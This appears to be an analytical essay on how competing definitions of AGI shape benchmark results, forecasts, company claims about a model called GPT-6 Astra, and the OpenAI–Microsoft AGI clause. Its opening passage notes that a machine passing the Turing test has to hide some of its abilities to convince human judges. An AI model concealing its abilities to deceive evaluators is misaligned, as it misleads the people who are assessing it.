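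The human bar in this test is an ordinary person, another student or online worker making small talk. But the test measures how human the machine seems, not what it can do. Judges would recognize a machine that instantly multiplied two six-digit numbers, so a machine has to hide some abilities to pass. It also doesn't need to learn a job or remember anything for longer than five minutes. GPT-4.5's score of 73% means it was better than real people at convincing these judges they were talking to a human, and it would be odd to call that exceeding human intelligence.

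### The tests side by side

Where a test has more than one human reference, the table gives each of them.

| Test | Reference human | Human score | Recent leading model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers | 97% and 98% | 98.5% (several models, November 2026) |
| | Average online worker, on public tasks | 64% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people out of up to ten | 100% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
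| | Average participant | 53% or lower | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Median of those who completed each level | 100% by definition | 100% with reasoning kept (GPT-6.2 Astra); 79% on the standard harness (Claude Fable 5.2), both November 2026 |
| | Average participant, on public games | About 48% | |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialists in over a hundred subjects | None published | About 57%, or 65% with tools (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
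| GPQA Diamond | Experts in the subject | About 70% (new experts) or 81% (those used to choose the questions) | About 95% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| | Experts in other subjects, with web search | About 22% | |
| Turing test, 2025 | Students and online workers | Picked as human 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 | 73% (GPT-4.5) |

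## How the choice of definition changes the date and the verdict

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about when machines would outperform people, and the answer depended heavily on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. The combined forecast from 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The forecast for machines meeting the same standard in every occupation reached 50% only in 2116.

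### Why two similar milestones were 69 years apart

In the forecasts, the occupations milestone comes 69 years after the tasks milestone. It should come at about the same time or earlier, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task a surgeon performs can presumably do a surgeon's job.

Slow adoption can't explain the gap if the researchers followed their instructions. For both questions, the instructions were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

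Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest that the wording changed how people thought about the problem. Researchers who answered the occupations question first considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine replacing a therapist may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the conflicting answers.

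The forecasts from 2023 are now badly out of date, but they show how much wording can matter. In the survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Over the following year, which included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the forecast for occupations moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Both shifts were smaller than the 69-year gap between the two 2023 forecasts.

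### Forecasts and the definitions behind them

Metaculus's two questions about AGI avoid some of this vagueness by listing tests. The weaker one, by Anthony, requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT
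- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Barnett's stronger question requires a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, high scores on tests of expert knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

Someone could expect a machine to do all the thinking the stronger question requires by next year and still forecast a much later date because of the car. The weaker question has an odd obstacle too, because nobody has held the Loebner Prize contest since 2019. Forecasters have usually expected the weaker question to resolve several years before the stronger one. *Shrinking AGI timelines* (Todd, 2025) reports that the median forecast for the stronger question was about fifty years away in 2020 and was 2031 in December 2024.

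*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, gives separate dates for separate abilities. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The milestones are close together because the group expects AI that can program to speed up AI research. If the group is right, choosing a much higher bar delays the date by only months. It has since revised its dates several times.

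Two of DeepMind's founders have also given dates, and both could be right because they define AGI differently. In October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*, Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The following month, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported Legg's provisional estimate for a system that only has to do what people can typically do.

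| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | One system passes four tests, including assembling a model car | Median of 2031 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI matches the best programmers | March 2027 |
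| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI becomes superintelligent | End of 2027 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | What people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, compares progress in AI to driving towards a region with vague boundaries, whose definition matters only once the driver is close. Someone leaving London for the Scottish Highlands can drive north for hours without knowing exactly where the Highlands begin.

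The comparison works well if the possible boundaries are close together and in the same direction, but they may not be. A company that defines AGI by economic value might train its models on office work, while one that defines it by learning efficiency might look for ways to learn from less data. A legislator writing a rule that takes effect at AGI also has to settle the definition before AGI arrives.

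### What Brockman and Huang claimed

By September 2026 some people thought AGI had arrived. When Greg Brockman presented GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that people might one day look back on it as the first AGI, but Axios reports that he left users to decide. He told Stratechery in an interview that either Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a claim about public opinion, which a survey could test by asking people what they require of an AGI and whether Astra meets those requirements.

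A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Other OpenAI executives had answered differently. According to Huxiu, one expected AGI by the end of the year and another put progress toward it at 80%.

Jensen Huang was more definite, writing on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived and that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counts two earlier declarations. Huang made one of them on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, that time with a definition. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman asked when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang said, and pointed out that Fridman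 hadn't said the company must stay that valuable.

Gary Marcus answered Huang's September post within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make him wrong. Marcus's complaint about definitions is more serious, because nobody can check the claim without a definition.

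Some of the experts who rejected the claims had the same difficulty. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson says she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Without such a definition, nobody can establish that Astra falls short either. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't, which people can test.

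### GPT-6 Astra under five standards

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. They include the Turing test, Wozniak's coffee test and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain. The Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and much of the evidence it needed didn't exist. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

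The Society also warns against crediting one system with what another has done. Days after the Astra launch, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra put it into a form a computer could check. The discovery is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra, which did not make the discovery.

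The table gives the position of Astra under five standards.

| Standard | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult, on every task | Unmeasured as a whole | Astra beat the median successful player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but nobody has published the wider search for failures that Legg proposes |
| Well-educated adult | Unmeasured | No published score under *A Definition of AGI*; GPT-5 scored 57% |
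| Most economically valuable work | Unmeasured | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| Best human on each task | Failed | On the remaining 4% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, Astra did no better than the median successful player |
| Major discovery | Unmeasured | Nobody has given Astra the relativity test; a different model found the Navier–Stokes proof |

Astra probably fails the typical-adult standard too. More than two months after Astra's release, Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so he evidently didn't think Astra had reached it. Memory is one likely reason. Astra invented a compact notation for keeping track of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but Huxiu notes that it couldn't carry this over from one task to the next, whereas a person would reuse a good way of taking notes.

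Memory would also be a problem under *A Definition of AGI*, which requires full marks on everything. But nobody has graded Astra against that standard, so its failure is still an inference. Roytburg makes the standard sound much harder than it is by presenting the ten Marcus and Brundage tasks as examples of what a well-educated adult can do. One of them is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adults can do. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" by that standard, which may be true, but the ten tasks aren't evidence for it.

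OpenAI could have provided better evidence on economic work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of such work, out of the launch materials. GDPval covers 44 occupations, so even an excellent result would leave many jobs untested. Johnson raises the deeper problem that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If a country doubled the pay of its care workers, care would make up a larger share of its economically valuable work, and a machine that couldn't do it would be further from AGI even though the machine hadn't changed.

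Economic figures are a poor substitute for a test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns from AI, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But firms can take years to reorganise around a useful technology. Employment figures are no easier to interpret. According to Huxiu, the European Central Bank found that firms using AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff.

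How much supervision the machine needs is more informative, since OpenAI's charter asks for "highly autonomous" systems. Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an earlier model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

Under lower standards, the verdict changes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks breadth is enough, so by his standard Astra is an AGI and so were the models of 2023. In *AGI is what you want it to be* (Interconnects, 2024), Nathan Lambert defines AGI as a generally useful AI system and says GPT-4 already met that definition. Fridman's billion-dollar company is also a low standard in one respect, because it requires no breadth beyond what the business needs, but it is still hard to meet. Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop, run by an AI alone, that fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000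 in its first four months. The shop opened before Astra's release, so its results are weak evidence of what Astra could do, but they make Huang's answer in March look premature.

The size of the disagreement doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived. Huxiu argues that it does, because a system that had really crossed the threshold would end the dispute. But only a system that met everybody's definition would do that, so Huxiu is implicitly using the highest bar anyone has proposed.

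### Moving the goalposts

Each side of the dispute accuses the other of changing the standard to get the answer it wants. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that critics keep raising the standard. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the boundary of "real intelligence" whenever a machine reaches it, and dismiss the new ability as merely mechanical. Chess mattered less to people's idea of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and GPT-4.5 attracted little attention when it passed a Turing test in 2025. A friend of the article's author thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike.

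The friend may be right, but first impressions can be wrong. Someone from 1995 might be amazed by a chatbot on the first day and notice after a month that it forgot every conversation. There can also be a good reason to abandon a test. Deep Blue showed that a machine could excel at chess without being useful for anything else, so continuing to treat chess as a sign of general intelligence would have been foolish.

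The opposite accusation is that companies lower the bar. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line to keep people and machines apart, while the leading AI companies now try to erase it. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman backed away from talking about AGI after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, although AGI is in OpenAI's founding mission and helped the company raise billions of dollars. Information Age reports that he has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

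One way to judge such accusations is to look at what people wrote before they saw the result. Forrester, a consultancy, says Marcus helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult and then "shifted the debate" to the harder tasks in his bet. But Marcus and Brundage published those tasks in December 2024, ten months before that definition appeared and long before Astra. On the day of the launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He did choose the harder of two standards he had endorsed, and Forrester is right that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence.

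Forrester also wrote its criteria in advance, in August 2025, which is to its credit. It defines AGI as software that acts autonomously in pursuit of goals across domains, by learning skills, collaborating, and building tools. Astra meets only the first of Forrester's four stages, "competent AGI", which requires a system to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system limited to one domain isn't general in any ordinary sense, and close supervision fits badly with acting autonomously. The first stage therefore falls below Forrester's own definition of AGI, and setting the criteria early doesn't fix that.

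ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns. It has released a harder version of its ARC-AGI puzzles each time models caught up, which didn't change that definition, though it may look like the clearest case of moving goalposts. When the foundation launched the third version, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Each version is an attempt to find something that people learn more efficiently than machines. This is a reasonable way to look for AGI, but it needs a stopping point, or the search could go on forever. Legg's proposed test has one, because his team gets a month or two to find a failure and has to concede if it can't.

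### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Under an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI for almost seven years. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the agreement through OpenAI's public statements.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights only to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft later raised its investment to more than $13 billion, so it had a strong interest in a high bar for AGI. OpenAI, whose board would decide when AGI had arrived, had an interest in a low one. The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't specify how to measure "most" economically valuable work.

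In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted a financial definition of AGI in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, but a narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertisements could meet this definition, and a machine with every human ability would fail it if competition kept prices low. The threshold also left room for dispute because it referred to the *ability* to generate profits, which somebody would have had to estimate.

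In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. According to Scientific American, Microsoft also gained rights through 2032 to models made after AGI. The panel removed the conflict of interest, and the dates limited how much depended on its verdict. But the panel still had to decide what counted as AGI, and Scientific American asked how it would do that.

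The panel apparently never had to answer. In April 2026 the companies changed their agreement again, and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause is dead, and Brockman's remark in September supports that reading. The two companies had excellent lawyers and strong reasons to get the definition right, but they replaced it with fixed dates. Lambert had expected a judge or jury to define AGI.

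This also helps to explain why Brockman could be so relaxed in September. A year earlier, OpenAI's largest investor could have lost valuable rights if the company had declared that it had reached AGI. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, his statement had no contractual effect.

### Doing without the term

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) propose going further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that the goal creates:

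- People assume they agree on the goal because they use the same word.
- A vague goal makes existing bad habits in science worse, such as experiments that no result could contradict.
- Researchers treat the choice of goal as purely technical, although it involves political and ethical values.
- A goal can win support through money, fashion or luck, whatever its merits.
- Engineers put off hard decisions about what a system is for by promising that it will be general.
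- People outside the field have little say in what it tries to build.

They recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of them, and more people involved in choosing them.

The history of the Microsoft clause supports their first point, and their fifth is easy to see in practice. A hospital that orders a system for reading X-rays has to decide which diseases it should detect and how many it may miss, while a company that promises AGI can leave such questions for later. But the argument doesn't show that generality is a bad goal. The language models that now translate, write software and prove theorems came from people who wanted one system to do many things, and a research programme that funded only specific applications might not have produced them.

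The case for tracking specific capabilities is strongest when somebody has to act. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that its models had become very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. Brockman told Stratechery that the company moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems and used Astra to look for vulnerabilities. OpenAI could make that decision based on the ability to break into computers, without knowing whether Astra was an AGI.

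Economists can also make forecasts without the term. Halperin looks at real interest rates, or interest rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in a few years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. His rule of thumb in Roytburg's article is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add roughly a point to real rates, so growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%.

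Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases, as if investors had hoped for more. Investors can be wrong, and interest rates respond to many other things. Still, this forecast is about something that will affect people's lives, and its outcome won't depend on anyone's definition of AGI.

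Specific measures also have a weakness, because they cover only the abilities their author thought of. An evaluator who tested Astra only for hacking, biology and persuasion would learn nothing about its other abilities. Burnell and colleagues propose a broad profile of ten faculties, which is more likely to reveal something unexpected and can be published without a verdict on whether the system is an AGI.
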